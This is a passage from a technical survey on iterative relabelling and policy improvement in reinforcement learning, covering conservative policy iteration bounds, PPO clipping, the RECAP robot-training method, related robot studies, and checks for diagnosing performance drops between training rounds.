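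4. Estimate new advantages for π_new, and repeat until no π′ offers a worthwhile gain.

The mixture is like SEARN's, and a small α again keeps the state distribution almost the same. To see how small α must be, let A be the average advantage of π′'s actions over the states π visits. Let ε be the largest size, positive or negative, that π′'s average advantage reaches in any single state. For a rollout of T steps, the argument is:

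1. By the lemma, each step contributes α times the average advantage of π′ on the new policy's states. The other actions come from π, whose own average advantage is zero.
2. The chance that the mixture has used π′ at least once before step t is at most α(t − 1). If it has not, its states at step t have the old distribution.
3. If it has, the average advantage of π′ can be lower than on the old states by at most 2ε.
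4. Adding up the T steps gives

J(new) − J(old) ≥ αTA − α²T(T − 1)ε

The first term is the gain that the old labels predict, and the second is the most that the change of states can take away. Because the second term shrinks with α², a small enough step always improves the policy if A is positive. Kakade and Langford give the bound for rollouts with no fixed end, in which a reward k steps ahead counts for γᵏ of its full amount:

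J(new) − J(old) ≥ α/(1 − γ) × [A − 2αγε / (1 − γ(1 − α))]

Here 1/(1 − γ) has the role of the horizon.

Suppose a task has 10 steps and a reward of 1 for success, with A = 0.03 and ε = 0.1. The first bound is then 0.3α − 9α².

| Step size α | Predicted gain | Largest loss from changed states | Guaranteed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0030 | 0.0009 | +0.0021 |
| 0.017 | 0.0050 | 0.0025 | +0.0025 |
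| 0.05 | 0.0150 | 0.0225 | −0.0075 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 9 | No useful guarantee |

The largest gain the bound guarantees is a quarter of a percentage point, at α of about 0.017. Above about 0.033, the policy may still improve, but the bound no longer guarantees it. The guarantee is much weaker for longer rollouts. With 100-step rollouts and the same predicted gain of 0.3 for a full policy update, the best α is about 0.00015, or 110 times smaller.

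Scherrer (2014), in *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes*, compared this algorithm with ordinary policy iteration, which takes the full step each time, and found that the conservative version can have a much better guarantee but needs far more iterations. Its guarantee also depends on good advantage estimates. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) points out that errors in a network's value estimates can make the policy oscillate or diverge, and that no version of the conservative algorithm that uses such estimates has kept the per-step guarantee.

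### Trust regions and clipping

A trust region is a limit on how far the new policy may move from the policy that collected the data. Engineers usually set the limit on the average KL divergence between the two policies' actions. A single network can then replace the mixture, and it can change more where the labels favour a change. Within the limit, training maximises the average over the old data of

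r × A_old(s, a), where r = new probability of a / old probability of a

The ratio r corrects for the new policy choosing actions at different rates but not for it visiting different states, so the method still relies on a small step.

PPO, the algorithm used for language models in the reward-model experiments, replaces the limit with clipping. Its objective for each recorded action is the smaller of r × A_old and the same product with r held between 1 − c and 1 + c. Suppose c = 0.2 and the old policy chose an action with probability 0.10. If the action's advantage is positive, raising its probability above 0.12 doesn't increase the objective any further. If the advantage is negative, the same is true of lowering the probability below 0.08.

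Clipping removes the incentive to move an action's probability beyond the clipping range, but the probability can still move further because updates for other states change the same network. Small changes also compound, so ten rounds that each multiply the probability by 1.2 would raise it from 0.10 to 0.62. PPO therefore collects new rollouts and computes new advantages after each short round of updates. This is fast in a simulator, but a real robot may take minutes to produce one rollout.

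### RECAP: relabelling all the data in each round

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe a method that reuses old robot data by recomputing its labels. The method, RECAP, came from the company Physical Intelligence in November 2025. It trains a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and returns robot movements. One round works as follows:

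1. Collect. The robot attempts the task, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator also takes over to correct mistakes.
2. Retrain the value model. It trains on all data for the task so far, and learns to predict the number of steps left before success, as a negative number. Failed attempts get a large negative value.
3. Mark the actions. The advantage of an action is the change in predicted value over the next 50 steps, minus 50 for the time used. Actions above a threshold get the text "Advantage: positive" and the rest get "Advantage: negative". Every human correction counts as positive.
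4. Retrain the policy. It learns to imitate all the recorded actions, good and bad, with the mark as an extra input. In use, it always receives the positive mark.

Suppose the value model predicts that 1,000 steps remain, and 50 steps later it predicts 930. The robot made 70 steps of progress in 50, so the advantage is +20. If the second prediction is 980, the advantage is −30.

Retraining the value model on all the data only partly updates the labels. If half the laundry robot's data come from a policy that succeeds 30% of the time once the shirt is held by one corner, and half from a policy that succeeds 80% of the time, the value model will learn an average of 0.55 for that state. An action that leads to success 60% of the time then gets an advantage of +0.05, although the latest policy usually does better. RECAP's theory has the same limitation, since with accurate labels it guarantees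 an improvement only over the mixture of people and all earlier policies that produced the data. Raising the threshold for a positive label partly compensates for this. The team usually set it so that about 40% of the robot's own actions were labeled positive, but they chose 10% for folding T-shirts and shorts because training on good demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow policy.

On that task, each of two rounds added 300 attempts without human corrections. The success rate rose above 90% in the first round, and the second mainly made the robot faster. Throughput, the number of successful attempts per hour, rose by 50% overall. For cardboard box assembly, each round added 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with corrections. The success rate improved in both rounds, while throughput fell after the first but had doubled by the end of the second. On two harder tasks, making espresso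 and folding varied laundry, data from the robot more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate. The espresso result took only one round.

Amin and colleagues also trained the robot to stop folding a shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds it succeeded 97% of the time. They attribute this to reinforcement learning without corrections, but their appendix lists 658 corrected attempts for the same test, so it is hard to say how much the labels contributed on their own.

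Amin and colleagues compared RECAP with PPO on the T-shirt data. They could not collect new robot data every few updates, so PPO had to learn from stored attempts. It needed a very small trust region to stay stable, and it still performed poorly. A method that gives more weight to high-advantage actions produced a policy that had a reasonable success rate but worked slowly. RECAP did better than both, but they started from a model that had not trained with advantage labels, so RECAP's lead may come partly from its pretraining.

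### A chess robot that did not improve

*VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (Kripner and Straka, November 2026) found no such gain. Kripner and Straka trained a small robot arm to move a chess king from one named square to another. They tested learning from rollouts in a simulator, which let them run 1,000 trials of each policy. They started with 1,000 demonstrations from a scripted expert, trained a policy that succeeded 32% of the time, and collected 1,000 of its attempts. They then trained new policies on both sets of data.

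Their first value model was large and trained for two passes over the data. It memorised the training episodes, and on new ones its predictions separated successes from failures no better than chance. Memorisation makes advantages useless because a model that has memorised an episode predicts the correct number of steps left at every frame. Its prediction changes by exactly the time that has passed, so every action has an advantage of zero.

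Kripner and Straka replaced it with a smaller model, trained for one pass and checked on held-out attempts. Four seconds into an attempt, before the arm had gripped the king, this model ranked a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. The policies trained with its labels still did no better than plain imitation. The table compares them after 79,000 training updates, with a margin of error of about 3 points.

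| Training data | Success |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 29.9% |
| Demonstrations and successful attempts, no marks | 32.9% |
| All attempts, marked by the value model | 30.0% |
| All attempts, each marked by a value model that had not seen it | 31.3% |
| All attempts, marked by whether they succeeded | 29.8% |
| Attempts with automatic corrections, marked by the value model | 34.7% |

The policy learned what the marks meant. After training on marks for final success, it succeeded 30% of the time when given the positive mark and 24% when given the negative one. But even with the positive mark, it did no better than a policy trained without the failures. A larger test with 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 attempts gave a similar result: the policy trained with marks succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 48% for plain imitation.

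Kripner and Straka's chess study differs from RECAP in several ways. It replaced the human operator with a program that took over when a failure was near. The program's corrections helped on the set of moves in the table, but on an easier set the policy scored 46%, against 50% for plain imitation. The model also had no earlier training with advantage marks, whereas RECAP's had trained with them on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The chess study measured only success, while much of RECAP's gain on T-shirts was in speed.

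The threshold for a positive label may also matter. The chess value model labeled 72% of the frames in successful attempts as positive, but also 48% of those in failed ones. RECAP was more selective, usually labeling about 40% of all the robot's actions as positive.

Missing human corrections cannot be the whole explanation, because RECAP improved on T-shirts without them. *Learning from Failure* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also tested RECAP without corrections, on five household tasks with a real robot. Each policy had 25 demonstrations per task and two rounds of 20 attempts. Average success rose from 41% to 61%, but only from 63% to 68% when training started from π0.5, the model used in the chess study. With 75 trials per policy, the second gain amounts to four more successes and could be chance.

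Labels on a robot's own attempts show which actions to avoid, but when every attempt from a state has failed, none of the recorded actions is worth copying. Chen, Zhang and colleagues therefore used software to generate corrections for each failed state. It produced several action sequences, guided by a successful attempt from a similar state. They then used one model to predict where each sequence would lead and the value model to pick the best. Training on the chosen sequences raised the average success rate to 85%, or 88% when starting from π0.5.

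The corrections worked only because the value model could rank them. From 30 failed states, the robot recovered 19 times with the top-ranked sequence, 10 times with the middle one and once with the lowest. Training on randomly chosen sequences instead gave 52% success, below the 63% from training on the same attempts without corrections. The team also retrained the value model on the latest attempts in each round, so that its training data included the kinds of failures it had to score.

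### Old averages and poor corrections

*ROVE* (2026) addresses both weaknesses of pooled value labels: they average over poor attempts, and human corrections are not always good. Its robot, a humanoid with jointed hands, is hard to control remotely. After taking over, an operator often hesitates or pulls the hand back before making progress. Copying every intervention, as HG-DAgger does, produced a worse policy than training on the original demonstrations alone.

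*ROVE* splits each intervention into an adjustment period and a recovery period. It places the penalty for the robot's failure at the end of the adjustment, so the value model does not learn that hesitation leads to success. In a whiteboard-wiping test that used a longer lookahead than the standard one, moving the penalty to the start of the intervention reduced success from 65% to 50%. The difference is three trials out of 20, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

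To avoid the average over old attempts, the value model uses an expectile, a kind of average that gives more weight to results above the estimate than to results below it. A setting of 0.5 gives the ordinary average, and higher settings are more optimistic. Suppose 70% of the recorded attempts from a state failed and 30% succeeded. The ordinary average is 0.30. At a setting of 0.9, the estimate v satisfies

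0.9 × 0.3 × (1 − v) = 0.1 × 0.7 × v

so v is about 0.79. If the successes came from the latest policy and the failures from earlier ones, this is much closer to the current value. But if all the attempts came from the same policy and the successes were luck, 0.30 was right and 0.79 is far too high. An engineer who knows which policy made each attempt can check this directly.

Over three rounds, the humanoid's success rate rose from 45% to 80% at wiping a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% at putting bread into a toaster. Each round continued training the value model and policy from the previous round's versions, while RECAP restarts both from the pretrained versions to avoid drift. Both approaches improved performance over several rounds, but nobody has compared them on the same robot with the same data.

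### Labels that rules can recompute

Labels based on comparisons within the dataset also go stale, but they are easier to refresh. *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling*, from October 2026, trains a policy on labels for the quality of each rollout, such as its speed or smoothness. The engineer uses a rule to score every successful rollout and divides the rollouts into four equal groups by score. The policy takes a quality level as input and learns to act at that level. In each round, the engineer runs the policy at the top level, adds the successful rollouts to the data, and recomputes the four groups.

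A rollout's label can change even though its measured speed doesn't, because a rollout that once counted as fast can fall into a lower group as faster ones are added. On a task that involves placing a part on a peg, the first policy took an average of 194 steps when given the top speed label and 308 when given the lowest. After five rounds of collection and retraining, the policy took 120 steps with the top label. Each round restarts training from the policy's initial weights because the old network has learned an outdated meaning for each label.

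Six rounds of 300 rollouts outperformed 1,800 rollouts from a frozen policy, but the six rounds used both new rollouts and new labels. Repeating them with the original group boundaries would show how much the relabelling contributed.

The method also worked on real robots. The final policy picked up 13.0 cans a minute from a conveyor belt, compared with 8.2 for plain imitation. It succeeded in 42% of attempts to carry wine glasses on a tray, compared with 31% for plain imitation. Training only on the best 20% of rollouts did worse than this method on both tasks, apparently because the discarded rollouts still contained useful examples. Unlike RECAP, the method uses no failed attempts, and adding them as low-quality examples lowered its performance.

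### Errors from a changing mix of states

A value model can also become inaccurate on states that no longer appear in its training data. *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Bharthulwar, Tao and Su, 2025) studies this problem in simulators that run thousands of robots at once. To save time, engineers often update the policy after only a few steps of each rollout. If all the robots start together, one update uses only early states, a later one uses only middle states, and so on until the robots restart.

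In a simple test task, each rollout had 200 steps and each update used five of them, so the robots restarted together every 40 updates. At each restart, the value model's squared error jumped above 80. The policy also lost accuracy on the early part of the task while it trained on the later part.

The remedy is to start the robots at different points, so that every update includes states from the whole task. With this change, the squared error never rose above 2.5, and the policy's accuracy dropped an average of 1.5 percentage points from its previous best, compared with 21 before. The policy was still changing in this version, so stale labels alone cannot explain the earlier spikes, which were caused mainly by the sudden change in states.

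Bharthulwar and colleagues found the same benefit on a simulated robot that stacks cubes in 100 steps. With eight steps per update, staggered starts cut the experience needed to reach a 75% success rate from 36 million steps to 16 million. With 32 or more steps per update, staggered starts made almost no difference. They also made little difference for walking humanoids, probably because the robots fell and restarted at different times anyway.

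Pooling data from many rounds also helps prevent forgetting, but the old states need new value labels. An engineer can get these by restoring each state in a simulator and running the current policy from there to the end of the episode.

### The drop when online learning begins

Many policies first learn from a fixed dataset and then continue learning from their own rollouts. Their performance often drops at the start of this second stage, even when the first stage went well. Errors in the value model can cause this drop in two ways.

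In the first, the values of untried actions are too high. *ROVE* notes that models that score individual actions tend to overestimate those outside the dataset. Suppose the best familiar action succeeds 60% of the time, and 50 untried actions would each succeed 40% of the time. If the value model's estimates for the untried actions have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate will be about 0.62. The policy will choose that action, and the policy's success rate will fall from 60% to 40%. The fixed data contain no attempts with that action, so they can't reveal the mistake.

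Penalising high value estimates for unfamiliar actions is a common precaution, but it can cause the second kind of drop by making estimates too low across the board. Suppose a familiar action succeeds 80% of the time but has an estimated value of 0.3, and an untried action has an estimate of 0.2. The policy correctly prefers the familiar action. During online learning it tries the new action, which succeeds half the time, so the estimate for that action rises to 0.5. The policy now prefers the worse action, and its success rate falls to 50% until it has tried the familiar action often enough to correct the estimate of 0.3.

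Each cause needs its own remedy. If values are too low, calibrated Q-learning stops the estimates from falling below the return that the dataset's behaviour achieved. An engineer can also run the pretrained policy unchanged for a while and update only the value model. In the example, this would raise the estimate for the familiar action from 0.3 to 0.8 before the policy could switch to another action. It would not correct values that are too high for untried actions, because the frozen policy would not try them. For those, the engineer can limit how far each update moves the policy, or avoid scoring untried actions. Mixing the original data into later training also helps prevent forgetting.

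A tight limit on changes to a policy's actions can prevent the success rate from rising as well as falling. Kripner and Straka froze their chess policy and used PPO to train a small network that could adjust each joint by at most 3 degrees. In four runs, the success rate stayed within the margin of error of its starting value.

RECAP's value model takes only a state as input and learns from how recorded attempts ended. Amin and colleagues accept that this is less powerful than scoring individual actions, but found it simple and reliable. Because the model does not score actions, overestimating untried ones cannot explain why the box-assembly robot's throughput fell after its first round. The team says this long task needs more data before performance improves significantly. That would explain a slow start, but not why throughput fell while the success rate rose.

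## Finding the cause of a drop between rounds

Nobody established why the box-assembly robot slowed down after its first round of retraining. A drop like that can come from chance, bad labels, forgetting, or a policy that has become more careful, and the remedy for one cause can make another worse. If retraining has damaged the labeller, for example, collecting more of its labels only adds more mistakes. An engineer can narrow down the cause with five checks, in this order:

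1. Test whether the drop is larger than chance would produce.
2. Measure the error of each labeller on the states of each policy.
3. Relabel the same old states for the new policy.
4. Test the new policy on old states.
5. Split the score into its parts.

### Check that the drop is real

Suppose the success rate falls from 60% to 52%, and each policy attempted its own 200 independent tasks. The standard error of the difference is

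√(0.60 × 0.40/200 + 0.52 × 0.48/200) = 4.9 percentage points

The drop is about 1.6 standard errors. Two equally good policies would differ by at least this much about one time in ten.

A change in test settings can also cause an apparent drop. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a language model that scored 16.7 points above its starting version with one way of generating answers and 23.6 points below it with another. Another of Verma's models scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions but 55.6% on a set of 500. The engineer should therefore rerun both policies through the same script before looking for other causes.

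Both policies should also attempt the same tasks. Only the tasks where one policy succeeds and the other fails help show which is better. The table gives two invented examples, in each of which success falls from 60% to 52% on 200 shared tasks.

| Result | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 94 | 70 |
| Only the old policy succeeds | 26 | 50 |
| Only the new policy succeeds | 10 | 34 |
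| Neither succeeds | 70 | 46 |
| Drop in standard errors | 2.7 | 1.7 |

In case A, the last row is (26 − 10)/√(26 + 10), and a difference this large would occur by chance only about one time in a hundred. In case B, the policies disagree on so many tasks that testing them on the same tasks hardly helps. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* and other guides recommend the paired comparison because it requires nothing extra. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that the engineer has to keep every task's result, since the same average change can come from many small losses or a few large reversals.

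Repeating each task also helps if the policy acts partly at random. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise from the choice of questions from the noise in a model's answers to the same question. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant if their results are not compared question by question. A paired comparison lowers this to 8 points, and averaging many answers per question lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang also notes that a smooth training curve can mislead, because every point uses the same questions and so the curve doesn't show the noise from choosing them.

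These tests show whether one particular policy is worse than another, but not whether the new data made it worse, because retraining on the same data with a different random seed also gives a different policy. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) changed only the seed and found that the resulting variance was about twice the variance from sampling test questions. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), the standard deviation across three seeds was mostly between 1 and 3 points but reached 6.9 on one coding test.

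If σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the drop to be detected, Verma's formula for the number of training runs needed per round is about

n = 16 × (σ/Δ)²

This many runs detects a real drop four times out of five at the usual 5% significance level. With σ = 5 points, detecting an 8-point drop takes six or seven runs per round, and detecting a 2-point drop takes about a hundred. Halving σ cuts the number of runs to a quarter.

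Robot trials are harder to repeat. They can also share a setup or an operator, so 200 attempts may contain less information than 200 independent ones (*Physical AI*, 2026). Sequential tests, such as the one in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), let the engineer stop testing as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to measures that carry more information than success or failure.

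### Score every labeller on every policy's states

If the drop is real, the next step is to check the labels, which requires a saved copy of the labeller from each round and some rollouts from each policy.

1. Draw 300 states at random from each policy's rollouts, with only one or two from any single rollout.
2. Get trusted labels for them, for example from careful human review or an answer key. No labeller may have trained on these labels.
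3. Have every labeller label all the states, and record how often it is wrong.

Scoring three labellers on states from three policies gives nine figures but needs only three sets of trusted labels, one for each policy's states. In this invented grid, labeller 1 was trained on policy 1's states, and labellers 2 and 3 are later versions.

| Label error | Policy 1's states | Policy 2's states | Policy 3's states |
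|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1 | 5% | 14% | 16% |
| Labeller 2 | 6% | 7% | 9% |
| Labeller 3 | 15% | 16% | 18% |

Within each row, the labeller is the same and the states differ. Labeller 1's error rises from 5% to 14% on policy 2's states, so those states include inputs it cannot label reliably. Labeller 2's error on the same states is only 7%, which suggests that retraining the labeller removed most of the added error.

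Within each column, the states stay the same and only the labeller changes. On policy 1's states, the error is 5%, 6% and then 15%. The last retraining must have made the labeller worse, because unfamiliar inputs cannot explain a rise in error on the same states.

In ordinary use, each labeller labels only its own round's states, so the engineer sees only the grid's diagonal: 5%, 7% and 18%. With the full grid, the engineer can split the last rise of 11 points. Moving labeller 2 to policy 3's states adds 2 points, and replacing it with labeller 3 adds 9. The first remedy is therefore to go back to labeller 2. Changing the labeller first and the states second gives the same split here. In a real grid the two orders can give different splits, which means the new labeller's extra error depends on the states. With 300 states per column, each figure has a standard error of 1 to 2 points, so the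 9-point rise is clear but the 2-point rise could be chance.

Published grids of this kind are rare. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) has one for reward models that judge recordings of a policy using a computer. One reward model agreed with the trusted preferences 70.1% of the time on recordings from the policy it had trained with and 67.3% on recordings from a simpler policy. Another, trained on the simpler policy's recordings, agreed 68.0% of the time on those and 68.9% on the other policy's. So a change of policy can make labelling easier, although these figures come from one selected model per row.

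A benchmark score cannot replace the grid. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that training uses the reward model only on the current policy's outputs, which may differ greatly from those in a benchmark. When an answer key exists, the engineer can check every output. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* checked all 25,600 answers in each training run and found that its reward stayed accurate, even though it had been calibrated on answers from four other models.

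Average error can also hide large errors on the outputs that matter most to training. Wolf and colleagues compared the whole distribution of their reward model's scores with the simulated judge's. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence, even though the gap between the average scores shrank over the rounds. It is therefore worth getting trusted labels for a separate sample of the highest-scoring outputs. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) similarly recommends searching for subgroups with a large drop in performance. A 2-point rise in average error could come from a 20-point rise on a tenth of the states, with no change elsewhere.

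When a row rises, the engineer can find out more about the states responsible. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, train a classifier to guess whether an input came from the old data or the new. Inputs that it cannot place confidently count as shared. If R_old(s) and R_new(s) are the expected errors in state s under the old and new correct labels, the total change is the sum of three terms:

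- the average of R_old on shared states minus its average on old states
- the average of R_new − R_old on shared states
- the average of R_new on new states minus its average on shared states

The first term is large when the policy visits more states that are familiar but hard, and reweighting the old data may then be enough. The second is large when the correct labels have changed. The third is large when the policy reaches states that the old data rarely contained, which need new labels. Suppose labeller 1 has an error of 6% on the states that policies 1 and 2 share, and the correct labels have not changed. The rise in its error from 5% to 14% then splits into 1, 0 and 8 points across the three terms, so nearly all of it comes from new states. Cai and colleagues warn that the division between the first and third terms can be somewhat arbitrary.

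### Relabel old states for the new policy

The grid can miss stale labels if the engineer checks only the labeller and not the labels already in the pool. To find them, the engineer relabels a fixed set of old states with the new policy in control. For value labels, this means restoring each state in a simulator and running the new policy to the end of the episode several times.

The old policy should go through the same procedure, because repeated rollouts differ by chance. Suppose the original labels average 0.30 over 100 states, a repeat with the old policy gives 0.31, and the new policy gives 0.55. The new policy's average is 0.24 above the repeat, while the old policy's two averages differ by only 0.01, so the old labels are stale. For advantages, the most useful figure is how often the sign changes.

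An expert's steering angles should not change in this test. If they do, the person or the labelling instructions have probably changed. Value labels normally go stale as a policy improves, so finding stale ones does not prove that they caused the drop. The engineer can check whether they did by training two policies on the same states, one with the old labels and one with the new.

### Test the new policy on old states

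A policy may also get worse because it has forgotten behavior it learned earlier, even when every label is right. The engineer can test for this directly by starting the old and new policies from the same saved states and comparing how often they succeed. If the environment cannot restore a state, the engineer can instead compare each policy's action in that state with a trusted label, although this shows only whether the action is wrong, not how it affects the rest of the rollout.

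Starting from saved states is important because ordinary rollouts may miss forgetting. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) gives an example with two states, where the policy already acts correctly in the second but must first learn to get through the first. The same parameters control both, so training on the first state destroys the correct behaviour in the second before the policy gets there. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) describes a related effect called policy churn, in which a few updates change the preferred action in a large share of states. These changes alone don't show forgetting, since the new actions may be just as good.

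Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, report a drop that they attribute to forgetting. They retrained a driving planner for five rounds on 272 difficult simulated scenes. In each round, they looked for states where the planner had made or was about to make a mistake, and a scoring program chose better paths from a fixed library of 4,096. In the full method, they also retrained the planner on corrections from earlier rounds. Without those old corrections, the planner's score out of 100 fell from 79.5 to 76.2 in the last round, while with them it rose from 83.0 to 83.5. A scene-by-scene comparison would show whether the lost points came from scenes the planner had already mastered.

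Another version in the same study rose from 60.7 to 67.3 over two rounds, then fell to 63.6 by the fifth, probably for a different reason. Its labels steered the car back towards a human driver's recorded path even when the car was far from it. Gong and colleagues attribute the drop to misleading labels as well as forgetting. The total scores look alike in both cases, but testing on old states would detect the forgetting and the grid would detect the bad labels.

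### Split the score into its parts

A total score can rise while something important gets worse. This is what happened in the full version of Gong and colleagues' method:

| Round | Total | Collision avoidance | Time to collision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.7 | 75.6 | 64.8 | 94.8 |
| 1 | 71.6 | 91.4 | 84.9 | 74.7 |
| 2 | 78.6 | 91.5 | 82.7 | 87.8 |
| 3 | 80.7 | 94.9 | 84.6 | 88.9 |
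| 4 | 83.0 | 94.5 | 85.7 | 90.2 |
| 5 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 85.3 | 91.8 |

After the first round, the planner was much safer, but its progress along the route had fallen by 20 points. Gong and colleagues suggest that it had become more cautious after training on so many dangerous states. Later rounds restored most of the progress and kept the safety gains. An engineer who tracked only progress might have discarded the planner after the first round.

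The labels may explain the recovery. The method was also designed to find states where the car waited unnecessarily or fell behind the human driver, and these cases made up a larger share of the later rounds. An engineer could test this explanation by checking whether the first-round planner slowed down in scenes that the original planner had driven safely. The planner was also trained on the test scenes, so the table does not measure how well it would drive in new ones.

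A combined reward can hide a drop. Verma trained a search agent whose reward stayed at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Recording each part of the reward, along with a separate measure of correct answers, reveals such a drop.

For agents, the parts can be types of failure. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li and colleagues had a language model sort the failed attempts to fix software bugs. The original 4B student submitted a solution for 52% of problems, and on-policy distillation raised this to 98.5%, so much of the improvement came from learning to finish the task. The finer categories are less reliable because they divide up very few failures. Repetitive loops made up 44% of the roughly seven failures without a submission under on-policy distillation, and 23% of the roughly ten under random switching. A category's share of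 failures can also rise just because another kind of failure has disappeared, so counts per 100 tasks are easier to compare.

### When scores stop rising

A plateau can have a cause that more rollouts will not fix. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (Chen, Brakel and colleagues, 2025) studied a simulated two-armed robot on nine tasks, such as putting a glass on a rack. The robot often stopped moving just before a difficult step, where the human demonstrators had also paused. It had idled this way in 84.9% of failed attempts.

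The team first trained the policy on demonstrations and on the successes from 5,000 attempts per task. Another 250 attempts brought almost no improvement. When a robot stops in the same place each time, its attempts add little to the dataset, and training only on successes discards them anyway.

Chen and colleagues therefore used software to detect idling and move the arms partway back towards their starting position. This raised the success rate by an average of 4.4 points without any training. When they trained the policy on the resulting attempts and also discouraged the actions that led to idling, it improved again with the same 250 extra attempts. On a real robot that inserted a connector, the same movement raised success by 15 to 35 points, though each condition had only 20 trials.

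Removing the pauses from the training data was less successful. Combined with longer uninterrupted action sequences, it cut the share of failures with idling to 3.5% but often lowered overall performance, probably because it also removed small movements needed for precision. After a repair, an engineer should therefore check the success rate as well as the symptom.

A language model can stop improving when its answers to a problem all get the same reward. Some methods sample a group of answers to each problem and reward each answer relative to the group's average, so a group that is all right or all wrong provides no training signal. Verma recommends tracking the share of such groups alongside the score on a separate test. If the share is high and the score is flat, the remedy is to change the problems or the reward. If the score is still rising, the model is learning from the remaining groups.

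### Warning signs that need no new labels

Trusted labels take a lot of work to collect, so engineers also watch for signs of change that are easier to measure. These signs help them decide when to run the five checks but rarely identify the cause.

Disagreement within an ensemble predicted crashes in the HG-DAgger experiments, but a policy can also fail when its uncertainty is low. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the variance of the policy's actions was about six times lower when the robot was idle than when it was moving. This was the variance of one policy's actions, not disagreement between several policies, but an uncertainty alarm would probably have missed these failures, which a check for lack of movement would have caught.

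Distance from the training data can indicate which labels to trust. Gong and colleagues gave the human driver's path a weight of 80% when the car was within 1 metre, 15 degrees and 2 metres per second of the recorded state. The weight fell to 5% at moderate distances and to zero beyond 5 metres or 45 degrees. Their method did much better than one that always steered back towards the human path, although the two also differed in other ways. The right measure of distance depends on the task. In the *LaWanle* tests, a small rotation did far more harm than a small sideways shift. Distance may also mislead, because a labeller can be accurate far from its training data, as the reward in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* was.

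KL divergence from the original model can warn of forgetting. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that this divergence, measured on the new task, reliably predicted how much a model had forgotten, under both supervised training and reinforcement learning. The measurement needs no data from the old tasks, but it does not show which abilities have declined. KL divergence can also warn of overoptimisation, but any fixed limit on it goes out of date when the reward model changes, as it did after Wolf and colleagues' first round.

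Divergence from a teacher means something different, and *Correcting or Continuing?* found that it can fall while performance gets worse. To find out which sign works for a particular system, an engineer can record each one in every round and compare it with the label error in the grid.

### From symptom to remedy

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drop shrinks when both policies repeat the same tasks | Chance or changed test settings | A larger paired test with one script | Correct the test and keep the policy |
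| New seeds differ by as much as the drop | An unlucky training run | Several seeds for each round | Retrain and choose on fresh tests |
| A labeller's error rises along its row | Unfamiliar states | Trusted labels on the current policy's states | Label those states and retrain the labeller |
| Error rises down a column | A worse labeller | Old and new labellers on the same states | Return to the earlier labeller |
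| Old states get new values under the new policy | Stale labels | The same relabelling with the old policy | Recompute the labels and retrain |
| The new policy fails from states the old one handled | Forgetting | Both policies from the same saved states | Add old states with correct labels |
| Reward rises while trusted quality falls | Overoptimisation | Trusted labels on the highest-scoring outputs | Stop training and refresh the reward model |
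| One part of the score falls while others rise | A changed trade-off, such as more caution | A comparison of each part on the same tasks | Label cases of the lost behaviour and run another round |
| More rollouts bring no improvement | Repeated failure in the same states | A count of idle or repeated states | Disturb the policy there or add demonstrations |
| Correct labels, but each round moves further in the same direction | A runaway loop | The estimated stability constant | Return to the best policy and regularise towards the expert |
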